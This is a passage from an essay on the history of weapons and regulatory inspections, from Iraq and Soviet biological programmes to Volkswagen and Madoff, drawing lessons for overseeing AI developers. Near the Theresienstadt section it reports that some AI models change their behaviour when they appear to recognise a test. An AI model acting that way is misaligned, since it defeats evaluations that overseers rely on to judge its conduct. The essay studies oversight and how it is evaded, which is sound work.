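During the first team's visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge calutron project. His testimony made it much easier to see how Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were related. He knew many of the sites, but he had no training in calutrons and no first-hand knowledge of how much enriched uranium the project had made.

Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and moving them around by truck. Inspectors tried to see this equipment at a military base at Abu Ghraib on 23 June. The guards kept them out, but they photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery moving inside. When Iraq let them in three days later, the base was empty.

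On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at another military compound, at Fallujah. Davis and Kay believe this was the first successful no-notice inspection. The guards again refused to let the team in but allowed some members to climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove some 30 kilometres around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired at them and searched them but failed to find the film. The drivers had left many loads partly uncovered in their hurry, and the photographs showed magnets for calutrons.

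On 7 July, facing a Security Council deadline, Iraq declared that it had worked on calutrons, centrifuges and chemical enrichment. Its engineers gave the inspectors seminars on the calutrons. If all 70 machines in Tarmiya's main hall had worked as designed, the plant could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

### Separating expertise, intelligence and access

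The inspectors learned from intelligence where to go and, through the defector, what to look for. Access allowed them to photograph Tarmiya's transformers and later to arrive at Fallujah unannounced, although Iraq tried hard to obstruct them. It took expertise to form a specific suspicion from an unusual power supply and to identify the objects on the trucks, though during the chase itself the inspectors needed fast cars and composure more than knowledge of physics.

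Gallucci recalled a day at Tuwaitha when the inspectors needed all three. An American intelligence analyst had asked him to look at a building because its position struck her as odd. His Iraqi escort said the army had used it to repair vehicles. Gallucci understood nuclear weapons technology but didn't know the equipment, and he saw an overhead crane that "meant nothing to me". A bomb-disposal specialist looked at the crane from the other side and found "Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission" written on it in English. Gallucci then called over the team's technical experts, who found that the building had held calutron test stands. The analyst's hunch had brought him there, and anyone who could read English could have seen that the escort was lying, but it took an expert to establish what the building had been for.

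Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, argued that his agency could also have found the programme if it had had the same intelligence, freedom to operate and political support. He had his agency's reputation to defend, but he was largely right. Within weeks of getting all three, teams led by IAEA staff uncovered the calutrons, although they included outside specialists.

More expertise alone would probably not have exposed the programme before the war. The inspectors could not enter the right buildings, and the intelligence agencies that could have directed them there were not looking for calutrons. Expertise could have helped most in the agencies, if someone had asked Googin or one of his colleagues which methods a country with Iraq's resources might choose.

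### When the suspicious object is innocent

The inspectors also needed technical knowledge to avoid exaggerating what Iraq had done. Press reports in 1991, based on the defector's supposed testimony, claimed that Iraq's calutrons had made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In July the inspectors' best estimate was 3 kilograms at most, assuming the machines at Tuwaitha had run continuously and very productively for at least two years. Iraq eventually declared about 600 grams from Tarmiya, most of it far below weapons grade, with an average enrichment of 4 per cent. To judge such figures, the inspectors had to know how often calutrons break down and how much uranium they waste.

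Iraq's aluminium tubes are the best-known case of a false accusation. In 2002 the American government claimed that the high-strength tubes Iraq had been trying to buy were meant for uranium centrifuges. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. The suspicion was reasonable, since Davis and Kay had reported that Iraq's earlier centrifuge programme acquired 300 tons of aluminium tubing for housings. Someone who knew only that centrifuges contain aluminium tubes would have found the new orders alarming.

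The IAEA's inspectors examined the tubes, the rocket designs and Iraq's purchasing records, and questioned the engineers. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. He added that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. American-led investigators who then searched the country also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

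The inspectors had to know more to clear Iraq of this charge than they would have needed to raise it. They had to understand centrifuges well enough to see why the tubes were poorly suited to them, and rockets well enough to see why an engineer might legitimately order tubes to such exact specifications. Even a correct finding can be ignored, as the IAEA's was in 2003.

### Finding inspectors who have done the work

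UNSCOM had to recruit experts from the few countries that had them. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that both bodies struggled to find enough missile engineers, munitions specialists, chemical process engineers and experts on fermenters. Few people had produced chemical and biological agents in bulk and put them into weapons, and those who had came from very few states.

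This shortage was hard to fix because the knowledge was tacit. A commission can teach a chemist what a nerve-agent plant looks like, but it can't give her experience of running one. It therefore depends on experts from governments that have had such programmes, and the host country may suspect them of spying. Iraq accused UNSCOM of collecting intelligence for a few powerful members, and UNMOVIC acknowledged a strong perception of American influence. An AI inspectorate that recruited from the leading companies would face similar doubts about its experts' loyalties.

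Governments lent UNSCOM its staff for free. Many sent their best people in the early years but tended to offer less experienced ones later. This partly supports the 1946 prediction that policing would not attract able people, but it is weak evidence of what the experts themselves wanted, because governments chose whom to send. UNMOVIC hired most of its staff directly as UN employees, kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced people, and built a list of trained specialists from more than 50 countries whom it could call on at short notice.

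UNSCOM gave its chief inspectors three days of training before a mission, and everyone else learned on the job. UNMOVIC, which had about two years to prepare, trained all its inspectors for several weeks in weapons technologies, dual-use equipment and sampling. This gave people from very different backgrounds a common level of technical knowledge. It also brought them closer to interactional expertise by making them better at talking to specialists, but UNMOVIC still needed people with hands-on experience. UNMOVIC credits the inspectors from other countries with additional skills and a diversity of viewpoints that could temper the experts' judgements. A few such people among those assessing Iraq in the 1980s might have questioned the group's certainty about calutrons.

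Both bodies also found that inspectors needed to know the host as well as the technology. UNSCOM often could not get the same people back for a follow-up visit, and their replacements spent much of their time learning about the facilities, the issues and the Iraqi staff. UNMOVIC had a core of permanent staff to preserve this institutional memory, but too few to inspect sites and write reports for the Security Council at the same time. An inspector who has been to a plant before may notice that a wall has moved or that an engineer has changed his story, which a better physicist on a first visit would miss.

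## What site visits can show and how hosts have deceived visitors

In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Soviet laboratories that had been developing biological weapons. The team included experts who recognised much of what they saw, but it left without proof because the hosts controlled most of what happened during the visits. Inspectors who can recognise a violation also need to get close enough to see it before it is gone.

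### How hosts limit what a visitor sees

The visits followed long negotiations over which sites the team would see and under what conditions. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in these visits and all the later rounds, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In 1992 the two Western governments and Russia agreed on 24 hours' notice, but the visitors sometimes gave notice on a Friday for the following Monday because transport was hard to arrange.

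In Iraq, UN inspectors had the right to arrive unannounced, but they could not always keep their destination secret. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, reports that Iraq demanded 15 hours' warning of helicopter flights so that it could stand down its air defences. The inspectors named a large block of airspace instead of a destination, but this still warned officials with a secret site inside the block. Iraqi agents also bugged hotel rooms and offices, and one worked as an interpreter for Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM. After 1992 the inspectors repeatedly raided suspect sites and found nothing, which Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, attributes partly to leaks. An inspector who finds nothing can't easily tell whether the tip was wrong or someone warned the host.

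The rules also determine where a site ends. Under the 1992 agreement the visitors could choose four Russian sites at a time, and disputes immediately arose over the boundaries of three of them. The parties eventually defined a site by its legal identity rather than its location, so the visitors couldn't fully explore suspicious neighbouring buildings unless they gave up another site on their list. In Iraq the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it also told them to respect Iraq's sovereignty. According to UNMOVIC, this loose wording gave Iraq grounds to contest inspections of presidential and security sites.

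Hosts also influence what their staff tell visitors. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to doing smallpox research, and senior officials then contradicted them. Iraqi officials generally let inspectors interview only a few senior engineers and technicians at each plant, and they videotaped the conversations. Inspectors who know what to ask still learn little if everyone who could answer is afraid to do so.

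Even a thorough visit covers only a short period. Ekeus pointed out that a chemical plant could make weapons for a month or two and then return to permitted work. If a plant does this for two months a year, a surprise visit on a random date has a one in six chance of happening while it is making weapons. Two such visits raise the chance of catching it to 31 per cent, and twelve raise it to 89 per cent. If the host knows the dates in advance, the chance can fall to zero, unless the work has left traces.

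### Sampling declared sites

Suppose a host declares N sites and has falsified its account of d of them. If an inspector checks n sites at random, her chance of visiting at least one of the false ones is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^d

This is the IAEA's sampling formula, rearranged to give the chance of detection instead of the sample size. If the host declares 100 sites, five of them falsely, and the inspector checks 20, her chance of checking at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. The exact figure is 68 per cent, because she won't pick the same site twice.

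That assumes she recognises every violation she visits. If her recognition probability is q, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − qn/N)^d

When q is 0.5, her chance drops to about 41 per cent. When q is zero, she finds nothing, even if she visits all 100 sites. Because the formula multiplies q by n, an inspector who recognises half the violations does as well at 40 sites as one who recognises all of them does at 20. This holds only if her misses are independent.

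The calculation is a simplified illustration that treats every site as equally easy to check and assumes that the host can't move anything after learning where the inspector is going. It also covers only the N sites that the host has declared, so no amount of sampling from them will find a secret laboratory.

### Biopreparat's cover stories

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no provisions for inspection. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation, developed the weapons anyway, and many of its facilities also did civilian work. Britain and the United States learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat research director who defected to Britain in 1989. After the two governments confronted President Gorbachev, he invited them to visit Biopreparat's facilities.

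Kanatjan Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director and escorted the team, describes the 1991 visits from the host's side in *Biohazard*. His organisation told the bus driver not to hurry and advised the institutes to stock up on vodka and cognac. Long speeches and a lavish lunch used up hours of the two days set aside for each institute. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the director warned the visitors that they might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine if they entered certain laboratories. In fact, Alibek had just had the place disinfected, and the visitors could have entered any of the laboratories safely.

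Christopher Davis, who led the British group, asked to see a building that contained a chamber for testing explosives. A Soviet scientist told him that the key to one room was lost and then that its light bulb had gone. Davis took out a torch, and the scientist tried to grab it from him. When Davis lit the room, he saw dents in the walls and said that somebody had been using explosives. The scientist said that workmen's hammers had made the dents.

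He had forgotten his script. Staff were supposed to say they had set off explosives to study how germs spread through the air, so that the army could protect its soldiers. That was a much better answer because the convention allows defensive research, and the same chamber can be used for defense or weapons work. In Leningrad the hosts had failed to remove a heavy milling machine, and an official said it was for grinding salt.

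More technical understanding would probably not have exposed the programme. Davis told Alibek over dinner that the team didn't believe a word they were hearing, and Alibek had expected anyone with basic knowledge of biological weapons to recognise the signs.

Better access might have given the visitors proof. At Koltsovo, the hosts kept them on the ground floor of a building where scientists worked on smallpox and Ebola upstairs. When the visitors asked to take samples, Alibek said he would need permission, which might take some time, and they did not press him. He had feared for months that they would bring equipment capable of detecting viral DNA. By international agreement, only two laboratories in the world, in Atlanta and Moscow, could keep smallpox virus, so traces of it in Siberia would have been very hard to explain.

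Pasechnik, an independent source, had already led the visitors to the right institutes. Kelly thinks the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of those places and made him more credible about others. Hoffman (2010) also reports, in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, that the experts left more suspicious. Alibek later defected too and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors. According to The Spectator (1993), Russia told the United Nations in 1992 that offensive research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Kelly recalls the same excuses about quarantine and salt that Alibek describes in his memoir, which supports the memoir even though it reads like a story Alibek had told many times.

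In November 1992 a commission of senior Russian academics investigated the Leningrad institute. They presumably understood its science, but they left the questioning to the British and American observers and concluded that nothing improper was happening. An overseer with all the necessary expertise is still useless if it doesn't want to find wrongdoing.

### Al Hakam and the missing growth medium

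Iraq said that its Al Hakam plant, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, made a bacterial pesticide and protein for animal feed. UNSCOM's inspectors could go inside, and many concluded that nobody could have produced biological weapons there, because the plant lacked the barriers that a Western plant would need to contain dangerous germs. Iraq had produced them there without those barriers and accepted the risk to its workers. As with the calutrons, the experts wrongly assumed that Iraq would follow the practices considered sensible in their own countries.

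The inspectors did find a drier at the plant that could turn bacteria into a powder so fine that it would not settle on crops but could hang in the air and reach deep into people's lungs. This made them suspicious of the pesticide story, but it did not prove that Iraq had made a weapon.

Better evidence came from Iraq's suppliers. In December 1994 UNSCOM wrote to several governments to ask about sales of biological materials. Israel sent copies of documents on a British company's sale of 10 tons of growth medium to Iraq, according to intelligence experts quoted in a Times report that was relayed by JTA, a Jewish news agency. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, and hospitals use it to identify infections.

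Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth media in 1988 alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year in total. At that rate, the shipments would have taken almost two centuries to use, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years. Iraq said the size of the order was a mistake.

The medium had also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less, because growth medium spoils soon after opening. The types Iraq bought in bulk were suitable for growing anthrax but did not include the ones hospitals use most. UNSCOM could account for only 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraqi officials said the rest had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots.

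Someone who ordered supplies for a hospital could have seen through much of this story. UNSCOM made a similar deduction about staff when Iraq claimed that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme. The inspectors noticed that Iraq had named senior officials and technical staff but hardly any managers in between. Noticing this gap required knowledge of how organisations work, not of how to make anthrax. The inspectors eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

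In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons industry, defected the following month, and Iraqi officials then led UNSCOM to a chicken farm where the inspectors found more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq later admitted making thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, and UNSCOM demolished the plant in 1996.

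The inspectors had spent four years in Iraq with exceptional powers, but UNSCOM (1995) acknowledged that the new information would force it to revise some of its assessments. Two months before the defection, UNSCOM had been able to consider moving the missile and chemical weapons cases to routine monitoring, according to FAS's *Deception Activities*. More access at Al Hakam would have added little, because the inspectors were already inside. They needed the suppliers' records and enough knowledge of ordinary medicine to see what was wrong with those records.

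### The laboratory that Theranos didn't show

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, describes how it handled a state inspection in late 2013. The company ran many of its tests on other manufacturers' conventional machines in one laboratory and kept its own device, which was unreliable, in another. Managers showed the inspector the first laboratory and told staff not to enter or leave the second during the visit.

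Laboratories routinely record quality checks, so an inspector can notice that a new invention keeps failing them without understanding the invention. The state inspector needed to know that Theranos had a second laboratory. In 2015 a former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal regulator about the company's testing. Federal inspectors then examined the laboratory and found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its device.

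The state inspector might have found the hidden laboratory without an informant if she had picked a few patients' reports and asked to see the machine that produced each one. At an AI company, an inspector could pick an answer that a customer has received and ask which model produced it. Both checks depend on honest records, but they make it harder for the host to decide what the inspector sees. The check at the AI company would not reveal a model that only the company's own staff use.

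### Theresienstadt

On 23 June 1944 Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross, visited Theresienstadt with two Danish officials. Theresienstadt was a ghetto in German-occupied Czechoslovakia from which the SS sent Jews to Auschwitz. Before the visit the SS had made prisoners paint houses, plant gardens and build a playground. In May it had deported about 7,500 people to make the ghetto look less crowded. The visitors followed a fixed route with SS officers and met prisoners who were forced to act out roles. Rossel wrote a favourable report and said that people were not normally sent on from Theresienstadt.

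Rossel didn't lack technical knowledge, and a doctor or an engineer on the same route would have seen the same gardens. Private conversations might have helped, though the prisoners had good reason to fear what would happen to them afterwards. He could have asked how many people had arrived in the ghetto and compared that with how many lived there and how many had died.

Rossel could have learned what to ask from an independent source. Two prisoners who escaped from Auschwitz in April 1944 had reported that the SS gassed thousands of people from Theresienstadt there in March. Their report reached Switzerland at about the time of Rossel's visit. A visitor who believed it would have asked where the deported people were and treated the fresh paint as evidence against the hosts.

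The Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt made matters worse, because the organisation now had a reassuring report from its own delegate. In the autumn the SS deported more than 18,000 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz. Machines can also perform differently under inspection. Volkswagen programmed cars to pollute less during official emissions tests, and some AI models change their behaviour when they appear to recognise a test.

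### How visits deter

Inspectors can influence a host even when they don't find what it is hiding. Two days after inspectors photographed the convoy of calutron magnets in June 1991, Iraq set up a high-level committee to decide what to do about the weapons it had kept. The committee decided to declare the nuclear programme and to destroy forbidden weapons in secret. FAS reports that Iraq had held back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraq destroyed most of these that summer but kept some weapons and documents for longer.

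UNMOVIC concluded that inspections also deterred Iraq from resuming forbidden work. Iraq tried to hide some forbidden missile projects in 1992 and 1993, but halted them once UNSCOM's permanent monitoring was fully in place. It returned to forbidden missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis said in interviews that the inspections had been a deterrent.

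UNMOVIC was judging its own work and that of its predecessor, and it says that even limited success depended on military, political and economic pressure from the Security Council. If inspections alone had restrained Iraq, it might well have rebuilt its chemical and biological arsenals after the inspectors left, but the American-led teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no new stockpiles. The evidence for deterrence is stronger for missiles. Iraq could legally build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so it already had the factories and engineers to move quickly to forbidden ones.

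Deterrence depends on what the host thinks the inspectors might recognise. Alibek worried about DNA detectors that the visitors hadn't brought. Iraq tried to learn how much UNSCOM knew and then admitted only that much, so its declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. UNSCOM responded by withholding some of its evidence. A host that can't tell what the inspectors know has to prepare for more than they can detect. Concealment also costs money and slows the work. Hosts given short notice have to clean up in a hurry and are more likely to leave something behind.

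However, an inspectorate can't rely on its reputation forever, because if hosts repeatedly get away with obvious violations, they will learn how little its inspectors understand.

### The Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol is the model agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997 after missing Iraq's programme. Under it, a state must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report its uranium mines, certain research involving no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of some specialised equipment.

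Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. At Tuwaitha, a calutron test stand was in the building next to a reactor that the agency visited, so inspectors could have asked to enter that building the same day. Iraq might have refused or invented an explanation, but a refusal would itself have been a warning.

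Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory test the dust for uranium or plutonium particles. This can work even after the host has cleaned the site. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before it let the IAEA take samples there, and the agency still found particles of enriched uranium. The inspector who takes the sample doesn't need to know how to interpret the result, because the laboratory can do that.

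States can decline to sign the protocol, and those that sign can shield commercial secrets and other sensitive information during a visit. The IAEA can ask to visit places the state has not declared, but it first needs a reason to look there.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no comparable system. States spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Kelly partly blames Russia's return visits to two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer in 1994. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits probably didn't harm Pfizer's business, but the industry became strongly opposed to inspection. AI companies also have valuable secrets, and they could react the same way after a single bad experience.

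### Proving that nothing is hidden

A visit that finds nothing is evidence of innocence only to the extent that it would have found something if the host were guilty. Take the earlier example of 100 declared sites, and suppose the inspector thinks there is an even chance that five of them are false. If she recognises every violation, checks 20 sites and finds nothing, she should lower her estimate from 50 per cent to about 25. If she recognises only half of the violations, she should lower it to 37. If she can't recognise any, she should leave it at 50, although her report may still reassure readers.

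None of this rules out an undeclared site. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a paper published by the National Defense University in Washington, reports that the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. Officials could say that it had moved to universities and private companies, and the Americans could not refute this by showing more former weapons buildings.

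A Soviet team visited the United States in December 1991, saw old storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons, and claimed that the Americans were keeping them in reserve. Kelly considers this claim an obvious attempt to match Western complaints about the Soviet programme. The team understood what it saw, but its government had good reasons not to be convinced.

Iraq made its position worse by destroying weapons without keeping records. It told the Security Council in 1997 that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". The inspectors could no longer match what Iraq had made with what it had destroyed, and they had already caught it lying. UNSCOM (1999) reported that it could not verify that Iraq's biological declaration was complete, even though Iraq had by then destroyed most of what the inspectors were looking for. It also could not draw up an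 account of the material, because it had no firm basis for either side of the account.

South Africa's disarmament was easier to verify. It had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons, but it then admitted this, invited the IAEA in and handed over years of production records. Inspectors could check the records against each other and against the remaining uranium. An AI developer that wants to prove it never trained a forbidden model will need similar records, and it can't create them after an inspector asks. If it routinely deletes its training logs, it may be unable to clear itself even if it has done nothing wrong.

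## Checks that demand less understanding from the inspector

An inspector can sometimes detect a violation without knowing how the host committed it. She can measure the result, ask a third party for its records, send a sample to a laboratory, read a sealed instrument or check a mathematical proof. Each check lets her rely on other people's knowledge in place of her own, but a host can exploit whatever the check doesn't cover.

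### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, and American rules limit how much a car may emit. In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds that the manufacturer knows in advance.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out what three diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. On rollers at a state laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre,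 about half the limit or less. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both as Volkswagens. The work was cheap, as CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, puts the award at about $69,000, little more than a third of what the team had proposed.

The engineers didn't examine the software that was cheating the test. They had scanned the cars for fault codes beforehand and found none. But they had to understand exhaust measurement and know which comparisons were fair. A cold engine normally pollutes more than a warm one, but the cars were already warm when the road tests began, so a cold start couldn't explain the excess. The worst car also emitted 19 to 90 per cent more nitrogen oxides while it was burning soot out of its filter. The engineers suggested an innocent chemical reason for this increase, which was far smaller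 than a factor of 15.

A high reading did not prove cheating. The third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road. Some road tests could also have missed the Volkswagens, because one met the limit while cruising at a steady speed on flat ground. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars.

California's air regulator then continued the investigation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to fix the problem. The regulator tested the repaired cars and found them only slightly better. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to installing software that recognised the official test, using signs such as the position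 of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during that test. The regulators had ruled out Volkswagen's excuses by testing, but the company gave them the explanation because it needed their approval to sell cars.

Road testing also works on other manufacturers' cars, and inspectors don't need to learn the software first. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) describes the same combination of road and laboratory tests on five Fiat Chrysler vehicles. But this approach only works when the rule limits an outcome and that outcome has already occurred. An inspector could check a company's promise about how often its chatbot gives customers dangerous medical advice, but she could not wait to see whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. She might also miss a model trained with too much computing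 power, because it may behave just like a permitted one.

### Madoff's trades

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, confessed in December 2008 that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme. He had told investors that he was trading shares and options, but he was paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations. Kotz (2009), the SEC's inspector general, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that SEC staff had never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

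The SEC could easily have checked whether Madoff had the shares he claimed by asking the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for American brokers and records who owns them. According to the ABA Journal, Kotz's report concluded that the SEC would immediately have realised that Madoff was trading far less than his customers' statements showed. Examiners wanted the depository's records in 1992, but they got them from Madoff. In May 2006 he gave investigators his account number at the depository and thought it was "game over". According to Insurance Journal (2009), he was "astonished" when they didn't follow it up.

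Inexperience certainly contributed. Many examiners were unfamiliar with trading, according to TIME's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, and accepted Madoff's explanation that he timed the market by "gut feel". A 2005 complaint listed about 30 warning signs, but the investigators who received it failed to see how serious they were. One was that Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic number of options. To see why that mattered, investigators had to know roughly how large the options market was. Private firms with no power to demand documents noticed the same signs and decided not to invest.

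But a junior clerk could have written to the depository, and at least one senior examiner knew that a man running a Ponzi scheme would not hesitate to forge his own records. So the failure to check with outsiders seems a more direct cause than the lack of expertise. The SEC's staff drafted two letters asking outsiders for trading data and sent neither. In one case they said the data would take too long to review.

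The staff did receive two revealing answers, which makes it hard to blame the omission alone. A financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades replied that his account had had no activity during the period in question. The official who received this reply did not follow it up, and the examiners under him testified that he hadn't shared it with them. Later, the brokers' self-regulatory body told investigators that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and the investigators took no further steps.

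Someone without a finance degree could have seen that those answers were alarming. But the examiners had focused on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, and the investigators on whether he should register as an investment adviser. Both questions assumed that he was trading. Experienced fraud examiners would probably have questioned that assumption first, so expertise would have helped more in choosing the check than in carrying it out. As remedies, Kotz was considering requiring examiners to verify a sample of trades with outsiders whenever someone alleged fraud, and teaching them how trades settle.

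The check works only if the outsider has a record that the host can't alter. Madoff cleared his own trades and used no independent custodian, according to testimony before the Senate Banking Committee (2009). His auditing firm had three employees, including a secretary and a semi-retired 80-year-old partner living in Florida. Even with an accurate record, an inspector can answer only some questions. The depository could have shown that Madoff's trades were missing, but not that another broker's real trades relied on stolen information.

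An AI developer that owns its data centres resembles a broker who clears his own trades, because outside companies hold only partial records of its activity. The chip supplier knows how many chips it delivered and the electricity company knows how much power the site used, but neither knows what the chips computed. An inspector who doesn't ask for even this limited information may make things worse, because her visit can give people unwarranted confidence in the developer. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, and this reassured some of them.

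### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration of nuclear material to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel at its Yongbyon plant in a single campaign in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for a bomb. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handled the purified metal. Laboratories in Austria, other European countries and the United States analysed the samples.

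Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the decay starts again from zero and works as a clock. After t years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is

1 − 2^(−t/14)

In a sample from mid-1992, that share would be about 5 per cent if North Korea had purified the plutonium one year earlier, 9 per cent if two years earlier and 14 per cent if three. The laboratories' results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

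They also compared plutonium-239 with plutonium-240. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have the same ratio. The ratios in North Korea's samples differed, which suggested that the plant had processed other fuel. The figures also implied that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed.

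The inspectors had to know which surfaces to wipe, and the laboratories had to know how to interpret the dust. The North Koreans apparently understood the technique less well than either. They allowed the wipes although they had no obligation to, and in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American national laboratory PNNL, IAEA veterans recall that "they didn't know what we could learn". The IAEA had only recently acquired the technique, after its failure in Iraq. A host that has read about the North Korean case will be more careful, so the IAEA can't count on the same advantage again.

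Once the laboratories had found the contradictions, the agency again needed experts to judge North Korea's excuses. North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly accounted for variations in the fuel's irradiation. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought they could explain a few of the discrepancies if they accepted the North's account of how it had run the reactor, but the glove-box measurements were much harder to explain.

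The samples also could not show how much plutonium was missing. If the extra material came from a small research reactor, it was a few tens of grams at most, but if it came from the main reactor, there could be several kilograms. In its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the IAEA could say only that additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", might exist.

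To find out, the inspectors needed access to two sites they thought held nuclear waste. They had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Satellite photographs the agency later received showed that the building had once had two storeys and that someone had piled earth around the lower one. The inspectors had walked above the buried storey without any equipment that could have detected it. North Korea refused to let them return. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and declared that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons.

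The IAEA had a second chance to settle the question in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the main reactor. It wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions, which could have shown whether the fuel had been there since the reactor started in 1986. North Korea unloaded the rods too fast for this and offered samples from the storage pond instead. By then nobody could tell where in the reactor each rod had been, so even the best laboratory could not have reconstructed the fuel's history.

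AI development leaves less of this kind of evidence. A file of weights contains nothing that decays at a known rate, and a host can copy or delete it without leaving physical residue. An inspector who wants to know when a developer trained a model has to rely mainly on logs that the developer writes.

### Instruments that show only pass or fail

Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. The inspector must confirm that each object submitted for dismantling is a real warhead, because the host could submit a fake and keep the real one. She could measure the object's radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. Since around 1990, engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but shows only whether the object passed or failed.

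*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two ways to decide whether an object passes inspection. A measuring device can check for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. The inspector might choose that warhead from a randomly selected missile. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that if she accepts a fake for the template, every later fake that matches it will pass.

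An inspector who reads a pass-or-fail light needs no knowledge of warheads, but she has to trust the device. When Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, their hosts showed them a green light to confirm that weapon components were real. One Russian replied that it proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery, according to Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). The Americans owned the weapons, had built the machine and controlled the room, so they could have made the light turn green themselves.

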